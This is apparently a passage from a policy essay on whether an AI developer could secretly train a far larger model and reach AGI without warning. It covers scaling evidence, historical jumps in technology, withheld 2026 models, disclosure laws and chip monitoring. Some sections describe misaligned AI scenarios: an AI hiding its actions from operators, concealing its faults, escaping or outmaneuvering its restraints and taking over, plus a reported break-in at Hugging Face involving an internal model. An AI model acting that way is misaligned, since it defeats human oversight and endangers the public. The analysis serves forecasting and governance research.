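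Those numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Later formulas separate the loss that no amount of compute removes from the removable loss, which falls faster. Under the formula used earlier to compare a checkpoint with the missing model, removable loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, so the hundredfold model has about half its predecessor's removable loss and a 10,000-fold model has about a quarter. But if removable loss is only a tenth of the total, halving it lowers the total by 5%.

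Loss falls gradually with compute under either formula. This is weaker evidence against the premise than it seems, because loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most of those words have little to do with whether a model can do an accountant's job.

### How smooth error can produce a sudden ability

If a single mistake ruins a 100-step task, a model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time completes the task about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. The table shows how the completion rate changes if the error rate halves.

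| Steps in the task | Success with 1% errors | Success with 0.5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% |

The same improvement is barely noticeable on the short task and makes the longest one about twelve times as likely to succeed. But the length of task that the model completes half the time only doubles, from 69 steps to 138. (Real models can notice and fix their mistakes, and errors per step needn't fall in proportion to loss, so this is only an illustration.)

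*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then did much better. The paper lists dozens of other examples.

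Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. A model that gets three digits out of four right scores zero if the whole answer has to match. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the same family of models improved smoothly. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

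A finer measure may help a developer forecast its next model by showing progress before the ability appears. This is less reassuring for everyone else, because an employer who needs correct sums gains nothing from an answer with only three correct digits. The all-or-nothing score may therefore be the right one for predicting when AI starts to replace people.

Later work did not fully settle the dispute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tests models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The 2024 study of why abilities are hard to predict, mentioned earlier, traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. Scores on these tests depend on the probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as the right one,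 and the probabilities of the wrong answers are harder to forecast.

A hundredfold jump would probably carry a model past more of these thresholds than a tenfold one. But AGI has to do essentially all cognitive work, which means passing thousands of thresholds. If they are spread over a wide range of compute, the share of tasks a model can do rises fairly smoothly, even if each task flips abruptly from failure to success. Premise 4 requires many of the thresholds to be close together.

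### The jump in years

Compute usually grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a model released the day after its predecessor with 100 times the compute would be about 2.9 years early, and one with 10,000 times the compute would be about 5.7 years early. Algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. By that measure, a hundredfold increase is worth 1.7 years and a 10,000-fold increase is worth 3.4 years.

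These numbers are small compared with the jumps that historians of technology have found. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for technologies that had suddenly leapt ahead of their trend. AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions from its own researchers and the public (AI Impacts, 2019), completed 21 case studies, and measured progress along 38 trends. Heninger later searched the same case studies for overhangs.

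For each trend, the researchers calculated the previous rate of progress and compared each new record with the value expected at that rate. Suppose a measure was at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If it is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a jump moderate if it equalled more than ten years of progress and large if it equalled at least a hundred. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real break from it.

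The researchers found 88 jumps of at least moderate size, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused a large jump that was also a clear break with the past. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to have them, so a third is roughly an upper limit for technology in general.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events and suggests why some of them happened.

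| Event | Measure | Years of progress | Likely reason for the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a much faster period of building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400, or 11 to 13 on a steeper trend | One engineer's decision to build an enormous ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electricity replaced ships |
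| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed within about a month |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted range at almost any cost in accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 for a military payload | Aircraft could finally fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | New design theory and a very busy crossing |
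| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending and a critical mass |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile that can go that far has to be fast |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | Discovery of a better family of materials |

Several of these involve a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to cross in 1903, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time aircraft had the range, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the crossing speed all at once. Similarly, somebody watching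 rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the sudden jump in speed, since a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. AGI might arrive this way if models get steadily better at most of a job but can't do it alone until they acquire one last skill.

The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, is the closest parallel to a developer simply building something much bigger. Its size was an input, like training compute, and the jump in size didn't keep the ship from being a commercial failure. It never filled its holds, and shipbuilders took about forty years to make a larger one.

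Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes those in AI look small, because AI moves so fast. Conventional explosives had reached about twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times, a 2,250-fold increase. At its current growth rate, training compute increases that much in 4.8 years, so a jump in compute of that size would fall short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. To reach ten years, a developer would have to train a model with almost ten million times the compute of its predecessor.

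So a hundredfold jump in compute isn't a discontinuity on this scale, and a jump in ability would be one only if each unit of compute raised ability much more than usual. AI Impacts found no such jump in the two AI cases it studied. The best chess programs never jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in neural networks, didn't either, although the trend before it covered only two years.

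How rare large jumps seem depends somewhat on how one looks for them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. It judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a big jump, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. For AI, it raised the estimate to 30%, with about a 2% chance in any given year if a jump happens at all, but acknowledged that it hadn't done this in a principled way.

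Commenters on that post disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a jump. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had announced four months before. One commenter considered it an almost perfect example of continuous progress, because OpenAI had found a scaling law, tested whether it would continue to hold, and found that it did. Another thought GPT-3 could have been on trend for loss and still have been a jump in reasoning or writing code. A third objected to the whole exercise on the grounds that progress in ships may have been continuous for the people building them but didn't look that way to the Aztecs.

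That last objection matters most for a skipped generation. A company's own researchers may see a smooth curve in their small runs and checkpoints, while outsiders see one ordinary model and then AGI. The outsiders' view is the relevant one if a jump is dangerous because people have no time to prepare.

### Recent steps forward

No developer has tested premise 4 by releasing a model trained with 100 times the compute of everyone else's, but recent models show how large the ordinary steps in ability are.

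Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The largest single increase was about 6 points, which is about five months of progress at the recent rate of about 14 points a year.

The same index gives a rough estimate of how much the hundredfold model would gain. If effective compute has been growing fifteenfold a year, a hundredfold increase equals 1.7 years of growth, or about 24 points. That is the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and four times the largest single step so far. The estimate would be higher if effective compute at the frontier has grown more slowly. This is plausible because Epoch AI found that, for a long time, the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At fivefold a year, a hundredfold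 increase would add 40 points, nearly the distance from GPT-4 to Astra.

Either jump would astonish people if it happened overnight. Whether it would produce AGI depends on how close the previous model was. GPT-4 was far enough from AGI, under the strict definition, that another 24 points weren't enough to reach it. The index also may not keep rising at the same rate with each tenfold increase in compute.

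Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more sharply. The test measures whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This rise took less than six months, during which the Capabilities Index stayed close to its usual trend.

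Very little of this can be confidently attributed to compute. The three scores come from models made by two companies, neither of which has published its training compute. Astra scored 62.7%, but on the same day and with no additional training, it scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it in different surrounding software, with features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage what it had already seen.

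The July score also let outsiders know that the test was within reach. If that model had been skipped, they would have seen the record go from 0.5% to 62.7% in one step.

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many tasks, very likely with less training compute, which is evidence against treating compute as a measure of ability at all. A developer could double its compute and still fall behind a rival with better methods, or leap ahead by improving its methods without adding compute. This weakens the claim that saved compute would be enough for a jump, but it also means a jump could happen without saved compute.

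### Would a slightly weaker system come first?

The theoretical argument over premise 4 is older than most of this evidence. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated an essay in which Christiano had argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. He thought the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one. He also argued that if a company can raise a large sum for an AI that could take over the world, someone could have spent half as much six months earlier on a weaker AI that would still earn enormous profits.

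Yudkowsky accepted that there is always some kind of precursor, but thought it might not be the kind that matters. The first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the plane that flew, but those prototypes weren't already flying at a fifth of its speed. He saw no reason why an AI with 95% of the necessary technology should have even 10% of the effect. His favorite example was the human brain, which is built much like a chimpanzee's, although humans have reached the moon and chimpanzees haven't got even a tenth of the way there.

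He also pointed to thresholds outside the AI. A system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, because they will catch it, but a system that can hide everything lacks that reason, so a small gain in ability would cause a large and sudden change in behavior. Another of his examples was self-improvement, where a system that improves itself slightly too little to sustain the process behaves very differently from one that improves itself slightly more than enough. But this example supports an explosion after the first highly capable AI rather than a jump to it.

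Christiano's main answer about chimpanzees was that evolution didn't select them for usefulness. The traits a process selects for can improve steadily while other abilities change abruptly. AI companies are trying to make their models useful, so usefulness should improve more steadily than it did in evolution. AI Impacts makes a similar point and adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, which are advantages of groups more than of individual brains.

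Yudkowsky replied that this explains why the evidence might not apply but doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. If a few changes to a chimpanzee's brain made it capable of building spaceships, then there are designs in which a small change adds many abilities at once, and AI researchers could find one too. He imagined researchers getting such a design to work for the first time at modest scale, then giving it 100 times as many chips. Even if early versions were weaker than humans, he saw no reason to expect the scaled-up system to take years to do something dramatic.

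They also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky thought it showed how a modest change in methods can break a trend. Christiano expected that progress in Go would look much smoother after accounting for how much more DeepMind had spent than anyone before it, though he admitted he didn't know the details. He thought sudden gains were easier to make in a neglected field, and that AI wouldn't be neglected by the time AGI was near, because companies would be investing trillions of dollars.

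Spending, at least, has gone the way Christiano expected. Events have also matched his prediction in the same conversation that there would be bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and that they would make programming much faster well before anything more drastic happened. Neither success refutes Yudkowsky, who said he expected impressive systems before the end but didn't expect them to change how things ended.

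Christiano also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started. His argument for gradual progress relies on people taking each opportunity as it comes. A long pause in training might therefore create a similar situation, with unused compute in place of unused AI researchers.

### Where a skipped model would matter most

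Spare compute alone doesn't create a threshold in ability. Any system that uses it to reach AGI could have a slightly weaker predecessor that used a little less compute or slightly worse algorithms. The exception is a new method that suddenly makes the spare compute valuable, so that a model built after the discovery can be far better than one built before it. This is roughly what Yudkowsky describes and perhaps what SSI hopes for, but most of the jump would come from the new method.

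If ability jumps at some threshold of training compute, skipping a model may not make things worse. Suppose a single doubling of compute, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ operations, takes ability from unimpressive to AGI. An intermediate model trained with 10²⁷ operations would most likely fall below or above that range, so it would either look harmless or already be AGI. Releasing it would therefore give people little useful warning.

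If the same change takes a millionfold increase in compute, the intermediate model would look impressive, but so would the one before it, and the public would already know that AGI was approaching. Skipping the intermediate model matters most when the change takes roughly a tenfold to hundredfold increase, so that the first model looks ordinary, the second looks alarming and the third is AGI. The argument therefore depends more on how much compute the change takes than on whether it is called a discontinuity.

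### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gives the most detailed estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task only if automating it would be profitable and companies could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

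He had little evidence. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2 by his count, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000 in compute. Scaling trends implied that models would master some language benchmarks with 10,000 times less compute than others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

Comparisons between brains suggest a smaller factor. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. "Extrapolating heroically", Davidson (2023) estimates in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points. An AI model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute. Davidson adds that humans have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, which would correspond to a tenfold increase in compute.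 But he notes that these comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale. Computers are already superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at others, so they might automate a fifth of cognitive work long before they can do the rest.

The factor may also be small because the tasks in a job depend on each other, and companies usually take decades to reorganize work so that machines can do part of it. If AI improves faster than companies can reorganize, a model that can take over 20% of a job may have to be nearly as good as one that can take over the whole job.

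To estimate the effect of a skip using Davidson's range, we assume that the share of tasks AI can perform rises from 20% to 100% by the same amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The next table shows the share of tasks the previous model could perform if the new one only just reaches AGI.

| Effective compute needed to go from 20% to 100% | Previous model, tenfold step | Previous model, hundredfold step | Previous model, 10,000-fold step |
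|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20% of tasks | Under 20% | Under 20% |
| 100 times | 60% | 20% | Under 20% |
| 10,000 times | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 100 million times | 90% | 80% | 60% |

On Davidson's best guess, a hundredfold increase in compute reaches AGI only from a model that can already do 60% of cognitive work. That would be a very large jump, but AI would already be a major subject of debate in governments and companies. If going from 20% of tasks to AGI takes only 100 times the compute, the same increase could start from a model that can do 20% of tasks, and the skipped model would be the one that would have shown everyone that AI was close to doing most cognitive work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped write Davidson's summary, preferred that smaller factor in a comment on it because he expected AGI to need far less compute than Davidson did.

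The 10,000-fold step covers all of Davidson's central estimate, but no developer can take that step by saving or moving compute.

The table assumes that methods stay the same while the developer prepares. A company that skips a generation and stays on trend waits 2.9 years between models, and algorithms become about 23 times as efficient in that time. Its next model then has 2,300 times the effective compute of its last. On Davidson's best guess, the company could go from a model that can do about a third of cognitive tasks to one that can do all of them. That comes much closer to the surprise the argument describes. But a rival that released a model halfway through the wait would reveal a system that can do about two-thirds of those tasks, so the surprise also depends on all rivals falling behind or keeping their progress secret.

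Davidson's model also allows for something like saved compute. He found that most of the cases where AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks in under a year combine a small gap with a sudden rise in the share of the world's chips working on the largest training run. At the time, he thought this share could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that by 2030 it could grow only 10- to 100-fold. The figures for late 2025 already fit that lower range. A three-month run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 460,000 H100s, and the world had about 16 million, or 35 times as many. Using all of them would cover most of a hundredfold gap on a log scale, though no single company could use them all.

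Overall, he put about a 25% chance on the move from 20% to 100% taking less than a year and 10% on it taking less than three months, though he considered the second figure especially shaky. He put the chance of a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress at only about 6%. So in most of his fast scenarios, AI improves continuously but very steeply, and weaker systems come first but are soon surpassed. Under those conditions, a developer might surprise people by keeping a model private for only a few months.

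## What outsiders would see beforehand

The fifth premise is that a company could prepare and train its hundredfold model without outsiders noticing, as it would have to do to surprise them. Outsiders might get a warning from the chips and power the company uses, from what its models and its rivals' models can do, or from someone who tells them, whether or not the law requires that person to.

### Chips, power and buildings

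The hundredfold run would use 1.6 million H100s for nearly nine months. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The run would therefore need more than two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. A developer can't build or rent data centers on that scale without power companies, local officials and chip suppliers knowing about them. Outsiders can already estimate the size of OpenAI's whole fleet of chips.

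Outsiders can't tell what a data center's chips are doing. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate data center in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The site had been public knowledge since early 2025, so anyone could have guessed that it would host a very large run, but they couldn't have worked out from it when the run began or how good the model would be.

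How much outsiders notice depends on what share of the company's chips the run uses. If it uses more than 90%, as it would have at OpenAI in late 2025, users soon face slow answers and tight limits. If it uses less than a quarter, they may not notice anything.

Outsiders can still calculate the largest training run that a developer's chips could complete by a given date. But this method gives many false alarms, because developers usually train far below that limit. It can also miss a real jump, because a better algorithm, such as the one SSI may have, doesn't show up in chip orders.

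The chip counts may be wrong. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. If chips can end up somewhere other than where the seller sent them, outsiders can miss part of a fleet.

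Hiring gives away even less. The leading companies recruit all the time, and a lab like SSI can be tiny.

### Released models and rivals

Most people judge progress by the models they can use. Suppose frontier training compute stays on its usual trend, so that a 10²⁷-operation model is due after 1.4 years and the hundredfold model after 2.9. If the leading company skips the 10²⁷ model, but its rivals are six months behind and release theirs on time, the public sees a comparable model after 1.9 years. The public then has a year of warning before the hundredfold model, instead of a year and a half. Every rival would have to skip its own 10²⁷ model or keep it private for a year for people to see nothing in between.

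The company could also deprive the public of the same six months of warning by training the 10²⁷ model and not releasing it. The main difference for outsiders is that employees would have used the model and could tell someone what it can do, and the company could let outside evaluators test it. If the company never trains the model, there are no test results or firsthand accounts to share until the hundredfold run produces a checkpoint worth testing. Skipping the model is therefore slightly more secret, but withholding it already removes most of the warning that products provide.

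Companies routinely have some private lead. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the public typically hears about a frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it doubles in three months and grows 7.6-fold in nine. So a nine-month lead is nearly equal to a tenfold generation, even though the company hasn't skipped any models.

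### The withheld models of 2026

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before letting employees use it widely, which they began doing on February 24. On April 7, Anthropic published its test results and announced that it wouldn't make the model generally available, largely because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Instead, Anthropic gave access to organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Outside groups, including government bodies, had also tested the model.

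For six weeks, the general public didn't know what Anthropic had. After that, people could read about the model, but most still couldn't use it four months after internal use began. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases and found that its gains were above the previous trend. If the company had published nothing, outsiders wouldn't have known about an unusually large step.

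Anthropic has since released similar abilities to the public in its Claude Fable models, which have safeguards that block or limit help in dangerous areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%. A company can evidently restrict a model's dangerous uses without hiding its general capabilities.

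In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal broke the news, and OpenAI then confirmed it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized and for telling them what it had done. Jain added that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and that avoiding laziness trades off against staying within bounds. The public learned more about the model's faults than about its abilities. If OpenAI trains the underlying model further and releases the result, most people will compare it with GPT-6 Astra and see two steps of progress as one.

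OpenAI also has an unreleased model that does mathematics. In October it published 722 of the model's manuscripts, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but the public can't try the model on anything else.

Outsiders learned about another OpenAI model because of a security failure. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that, according to OpenAI's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. OpenAI might never have mentioned this model publicly if the model hadn't attacked another company.

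The public knew about Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra while their developers were withholding them, which suggests that outsiders would get some warning. This evidence is weak because we can't count withheld models that never became public.

### Lifland's case against delaying release alone

In July 2026, Eli Lifland argued in the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* that a developer shouldn't delay a public release unless it also slows development and internal use. Anthropic's decision on Mythos was one of his concerns.

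He starts with how a misaligned AI, one whose goals aren't what its makers intended, might take over. A company first uses an AI privately for AI research, and that AI builds a more capable successor, which the company then releases. If the successor is able and willing to take over, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it to build the next one. The takeover happens after a public release, but the AI's goals depend on the earlier AI that built it inside the company, so a safety test just before release comes too late.

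Lifland doubts that a company could avoid this by never releasing an AI capable of taking over. The AI might seem safe in tests, outmaneuver the people trying to restrain it, or escape. Rivals or foreign spies might also steal and release it. And the company would face pressure to release something so useful.

Delaying a model's release gives society less time to understand what AI can do and react to it. A few people have the strongest AI to themselves, and outside safety researchers have to study weaker models. Lifland thinks that giving access to selected partners, as Anthropic did, misses most of the benefits of a full release.

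The main objection he considers is misuse. He accepts that withholding a model probably makes AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons less likely for weeks or months. He finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because a release also shows people the risks and lets many more defenders use the model. He thinks delay is probably harmful over longer periods. The balance also differs by threat. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a company can more easily make its model refuse to help with them without also hurting defenders.

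A company could try to keep the gap wide permanently, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. Lifland concedes that this may be the best strategy against misuse in the near and medium term. But it would take a lot of discipline and cost a lot of revenue, and if public models later made a sudden jump, people would be less prepared for it.

He thinks the biggest drawback of public release may instead be that rivals can use the model in their own research or distill it. That would bring dangerous AI closer and shrink the leader's lead. He guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this, but says he is far from confident and could easily change his mind.

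The takeover argument only works if AI does much of the research that produces the next AI. Lifland's point about preparation would hold even if humans did all the research, because people outside the company would be just as unprepared for a hundredfold model that followed an unreleased intermediate one.

The Mythos Preview release suggests he may be too pessimistic about limited access. From April, anyone, including governments and rivals, could read Anthropic's test results. But a few partners who are allowed to use a model only for cyber defense won't discover how it could affect accountants' jobs, and most people don't read long technical documents.

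### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo worries about a company keeping the existence of AGI itself secret. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, which is stricter than the definition used here. He predicted that only company leaders, security staff and a few research teams would know what the newest systems could do, while the company used those systems to build better ones.

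A few dozen people would then have to decide whether the AI was trustworthy. They would have a strong incentive to believe they hadn't taken huge risks, and the worst faults are those an AI tries to conceal. Kokotajlo thought that, with so few people checking, the most likely outcome was a misaligned AI that its makers believed was safe. Even if the AI did what it was told, a tiny group would have the means to take over the government.

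He used to think openness was more dangerous, since announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected China to find out even if the American public didn't. The leaders of the US atomic bomb project hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but Soviet spies found out about it.

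He proposes that companies disclose their models without making them freely available. Once its AI reaches certain scores, a company would publish its best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally. It would also publish its reasons for thinking the AI is safe and let employees criticize those reasons in public. The AI Futures Project was still asking for this kind of openness in July 2026, when Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up the model.

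The obvious problem is that published scores would also show rivals which research directions are working and help them raise money. This matters less the more they already know. A US company probably doesn't spy on its competitors as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so Kokotajlo's reply is more convincing for China than for US rivals.

### What the law requires

Current laws apply at different stages of a training run, and much of the information goes to officials rather than the public. The table follows a large commercial developer through a hundredfold run.

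| Stage | What the developer has to report | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Nothing about the planned run | Nobody |
| During training | EU: notice that the model is above 10²⁵ operations, if the law covers it | European Commission |
| Internal use | California: summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | State emergency office |
| Release | California, and New York from January 2027: a transparency report | The public |

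The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model qualifies. The Commission considers a model's life to begin when its large pre-training run starts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), so a developer's duties can begin long before it has a product. On 1.6 million H100s, the hundredfold run would pass 10²⁵ operations in about six hours.

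As an early warning, this has two weaknesses. The original GPT-4 was already above the threshold, so crossing it doesn't distinguish the hundredfold run from an ordinary one. And lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the law under which it does, along with objections, including an exception for scientific research and development. Andrš warns companies not to assume that they are exempt. The EU can at least ask developers for information. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) reports that three weeks later its AI Office sent leading developers formal requests for details of their security practices.

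California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the hundredfold run would reach in under three days. But several of the law's main duties, including the reports on internal use, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A straight-shot company with no sales wouldn't have to file those reports, no matter how large its run was.

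Large developers must also publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework must cover models that only employees use, and that companies must consider whether such a model could get around their internal oversight. But a framework describes how a company handles risk in general and need not reveal which models it is training. The company publishes the transparency report, which describes a particular model, only when it is about to release that model.

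California is the clearest example of a government that asks companies about internal use, but they submit their risk summaries confidentially, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A training run without such an incident wouldn't trigger either deadline.

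California also has few ways to check what companies tell it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement it, concluded that the state still needed better ways to evaluate models and had to make sure companies reported enough about serious incidents.

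New York's RAISE Act requires a similar report before release. Illinois will add yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. Tam's *United States*, a survey of the rules for developers, describes a federal approach that still relies largely on voluntary commitments.

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about very large computing clusters and about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, whether planned or under way. Officials would have heard about the hundredfold run before it began, though the public might not have. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

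### Leaks and whistleblowers

Employees may reveal a secret run even when the law doesn't require the company to disclose it. How likely this is depends mostly on how many of them know. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of telling a reporter during the run. With 500 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. With 30, it is 14%. Kokotajlo expects companies to divide their staff into smaller groups, and fewer people will have to know as AI does more of the research.

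SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue if the company retaliates. That helps someone who wants to warn the state of California, but it might not help much if the president already knows about a secret AGI project and supports it. Kokotajlo worries about this case because he expects the project's leaders to bring in the White House early, so that the president will regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

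Outsiders might not believe a true leak about a secret AGI project, because it could sound much like the unconfirmed hints from SSI's investors. After years of exaggerated claims about AI, they would have good reason to ignore the leak unless it came with test results or the company confirmed it.

### Proposals for earlier warning

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticized SB 53, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These disclosures could reveal that a company was relying on an unreleased model.

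Three bills before Congress would go further. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, though it is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. A federal testing center could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or how fast the company increases the inputs to training. In principle, the center could forbid any step larger than tenfold. Most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, twice as long as the hundredfold run would take. The MONITOR Act would require approval only before a release, so it wouldn't stop a company from training a model and keeping it private.

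Other proposals would track the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would locate existing chips using sales records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

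The hundredfold run is 10,000 times over their limit and needs 100,000 times as many chips as they would allow outside monitored sites. A government that only wanted to know about runs of this size could use a much simpler register, covering perhaps a few dozen of the largest sites, though it would show only where the chips were.

Inspectors would need access to the machines to find out what they were doing, or chips that can report their own use and resist tampering. Scher and colleagues want to develop such chips, and would rely on physical access at first. Inspectors can look for pre-training by measuring how much data the servers exchange, because pre-training requires chips to share results constantly, while serving users mostly involves sending text. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because much of it consists of having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like serving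 users. A developer could do that part on declared chips and adjust the model on a smaller number of hidden ones.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. They also acknowledge that new methods could undermine it, so they would restrict some AI research too. Better methods could also undermine a simple register. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 1.6 million H100s today will take about 180,000 in two years, and the government would have to keep lowering its threshold to notice.

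## Safety methods that depend on small steps

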